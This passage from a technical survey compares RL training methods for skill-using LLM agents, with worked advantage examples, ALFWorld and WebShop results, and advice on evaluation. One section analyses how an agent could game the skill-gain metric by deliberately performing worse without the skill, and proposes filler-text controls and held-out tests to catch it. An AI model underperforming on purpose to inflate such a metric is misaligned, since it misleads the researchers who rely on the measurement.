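SKILLC uses the same comparison for the opposite purpose, to teach the agent to work without its skills. In ALFWorld it typically gives the skill to four of a task's eight rollouts, and it trains on all eight. The advantage is

with the skill: overall term + 0.4 × (own-group term − *C*)

without the skill: overall term + 0.4 × (own-group term + *C*)

The overall term compares a rollout's reward with the rewards in the whole batch, while the own-group term uses only rollouts of the same task under the same condition. *C* is the smoothed gap between average rewards with and without the skill, multiplied by a strength setting. If the gap is negative, *C* is zero. The strength is close to 1 while the skill clearly helps on validation tasks and falls as that benefit shrinks.

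If three of four attempts succeed with the skill and one of four succeeds without it, *C* is 0.5, and the mean and standard deviation of the batch's rewards are also both 0.5.

| Rollout | Overall term | Own-group term | Correction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the skill | +1.00 | +0.58 | −0.50 | +1.03 |
| Failure with the skill | −1.00 | −1.73 | −0.50 | −1.89 |
| Success without the skill | +1.00 | +1.73 | +0.50 | +1.89 |
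| Failure without the skill | −1.00 | −0.58 | +0.50 | −1.03 |

The success without the skill gets nearly twice the weight of a success with it, mostly because the own-group term gives more weight to successes that are rare under their own condition.

*C* has the same limitation as the Skill0.5 offset. The training schedule determines which rollouts get the skill, and within each condition every rollout of the task gets the same correction, so the correction's direct effect roughly averages out. However, SKILLC can directly train the agent to succeed without the skill, because it trains on rollouts that don't get the skill.

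The correction may still matter in practice. Lin and colleagues found that success was around 85% with a weaker setting, while a stronger one made late training unstable and success ended near 80%. Success was 87.3% when they put all of a task's rollouts under one condition, and 88.4% when they normalised rewards across both conditions.

Without skills in the prompt, the full method reached 90.6% on ALFWorld and 74.0% on WebShop, compared with 85.9% and 70.9% for SKILL0. The largest improvement was on two-object tasks, where success rose from 55.5% to 88.9%. On plain placing tasks, which are easy, it fell from 100.0% to 88.5%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the gap is not very informative when the agent already succeeds almost every time, so the method may withdraw a skill too early.

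Training steps took 26% longer than with plain GRPO at step 50 and 21% longer at step 150. Lin and colleagues estimate the total extra compute at about 30%.

### Rewarding success with the skill

D2Skill also divides each group of eight rollouts in half and trains on both halves, but it favours the half that has skills. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Dual-Granularity Skill Bank for Agentic RL*, add a bonus to the reward of each rollout that has them:

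bonus = λ × (success − success rate without skills)

Each rollout scores 1 for success or 0 for failure, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose λ is 0.5, and three of four rollouts succeed with skills and two of four without them. A success with skills then earns 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25, and a failure with skills earns −0.25. Rollouts without skills earn the usual 1 or 0. After GRPO normalises all eight rewards together, a success has an advantage of +0.92 with skills and +0.51 without them.

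The bonus makes success and failure count for more when the skill is in the prompt. Like the other signals based on the gain, it doesn't depend on what the agent did with the text, so the agent is rewarded as much for succeeding out of habit as for succeeding by following the skill.

With Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, D2Skill reached 72.7% and plain GRPO 53.9%. When the half without skills was removed, D2Skill reached 68.8%, or five fewer tasks out of 128. This also removed both the bonus and the comparison used to rate skills, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. D2Skill took 25.6 hours to train, compared with 20.8 for GRPO.

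Tu and colleagues also tested the trained agents without skills, and these agents did about as well as the GRPO agents or better. A bonus for success with skills therefore didn't stop the agents from learning to work without skills, probably because half of their training rollouts didn't include any.

### Raising the gain by doing worse without the skill

The gain is a difference, so it can rise because the agent does better with the skill or because it does worse without it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time with the skill and 70% without it has a gain of 0.20. If its success without the skill drops to 40% while its success with the skill stays at 90%, the gain rises to 0.50.

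Such an agent might have learned to perform normally when the prompt has a skills section and poorly when it doesn't, without reading the skill itself. Replacing the skill with filler of equal length would reveal this, because the agent would do just as well with the filler.

The danger is clearest when developers choose between checkpoints or training settings by their gain from the skill. Anything that makes the agent perform worse without the skill then looks like an improvement. During training, the danger depends on which rollouts the method learns from.

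Skill0.5 doesn't train on the rollouts without the skill, so no update directly rewards the agent for failing or succeeding in them. If training with the skill makes the agent worse without it, the gain rises and the penalty can turn into a bonus. A decline across all tasks would also raise the recent average, which would soon cancel the bonus, but a decline on only one kind of task could keep the offset for those tasks high.

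Agents can perform worse without skills even when they weren't trained to increase the gain from having them. In the SKILL0 experiments, for example, an agent had come to depend on its skills.

D2Skill gives a larger bonus when the rollouts without skills fail, but it also trains those rollouts to succeed, which counteracts any decline in performance without skills. *UCOB* (2026) compares the two kinds of rollout on the same task and uses the kind with the higher return to teach the other. The agent learns to act the same way without the skill when the skill helps, and to correct its behavior with the skill when the skill misleads.

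SKILLC has the reverse weakness, because the gap between performance with and without the skill can also close when the agent gets worse with the skill. SKILLC limits this by rewarding success with the skill. But its training schedule treats a closed gap as a sign that the agent has internalised the skill, so it could withdraw the skill text from an agent that had merely stopped benefiting from it.

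*TalentRL* uses its control rollouts only to credit the agent's choice of talent, not to train how it carries out the task. The credit is the average of three differences in score between the full rollout and the controls. The control without skills keeps the talent's guidance, so a talent with bad guidance could look valuable if the skills repaired the damage. The control without the guidance counteracts this, because bad guidance can lower the full rollout's score but not that control's.

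These weaknesses follow from the designs, but none of the results above shows an agent that learned to fail without its skill in order to raise its gain.

### Keeping a separate test

Once the gain influences training, a large gain at the end is weak evidence of skill use, because the agent may have reached it in one of these other ways. The tester should compare the agent's success rates with and without the skill to those of an agent trained without the penalty. Suppose the agent trained without the penalty scores 0.90 with the skill and 0.75 without it, and the penalised agent scores 0.91 and 0.60. The gain is 0.31 instead of 0.15, but 0.15 of the 0.16 increase comes from doing worse without the skill.

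The tester also needs tasks and skills that played no part in training, including as a source of rewards. *SKILLMASTER* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent write or revise a skill after each attempt. The system then tries four related tasks with the old skills and with the changed ones, rewards the edit according to the difference in results, and keeps it only if the reward is positive. These four tasks come from a separate pool, so the agent can't earn the reward by memorising its training tasks. But the pool determines which edits are kept, so it is part of training and can't also serve as the final test.

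Validation tasks similarly stop being an independent test when researchers use them to choose a checkpoint. Tu and colleagues tested D2Skill on 128 validation tasks every five steps for 160 steps and reported the best result, so any of about 32 evaluations could have produced a high score by chance.

In the SkillGate experiments, the test tasks all called for different skills from the training tasks, and no training tasks came from the Claw-Eval benchmark. On 147 Claw-Eval tasks, the SkillGate agent opened the right skill 79.6% of the time and the outcome-only agent 49.7%, so its advantage in choosing skills carried over to new ones. The difference in task success was much smaller, at 61.2% against 57.8%, a gap of five tasks.

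The test should also be of a different kind from the one used in training, since an agent may have adapted to whether the skills section is present. For Skill0.5, a tester could take the versions trained with and without the penalty, add a harmless instruction to the skills for unseen kinds of task, and count how often each version follows it.
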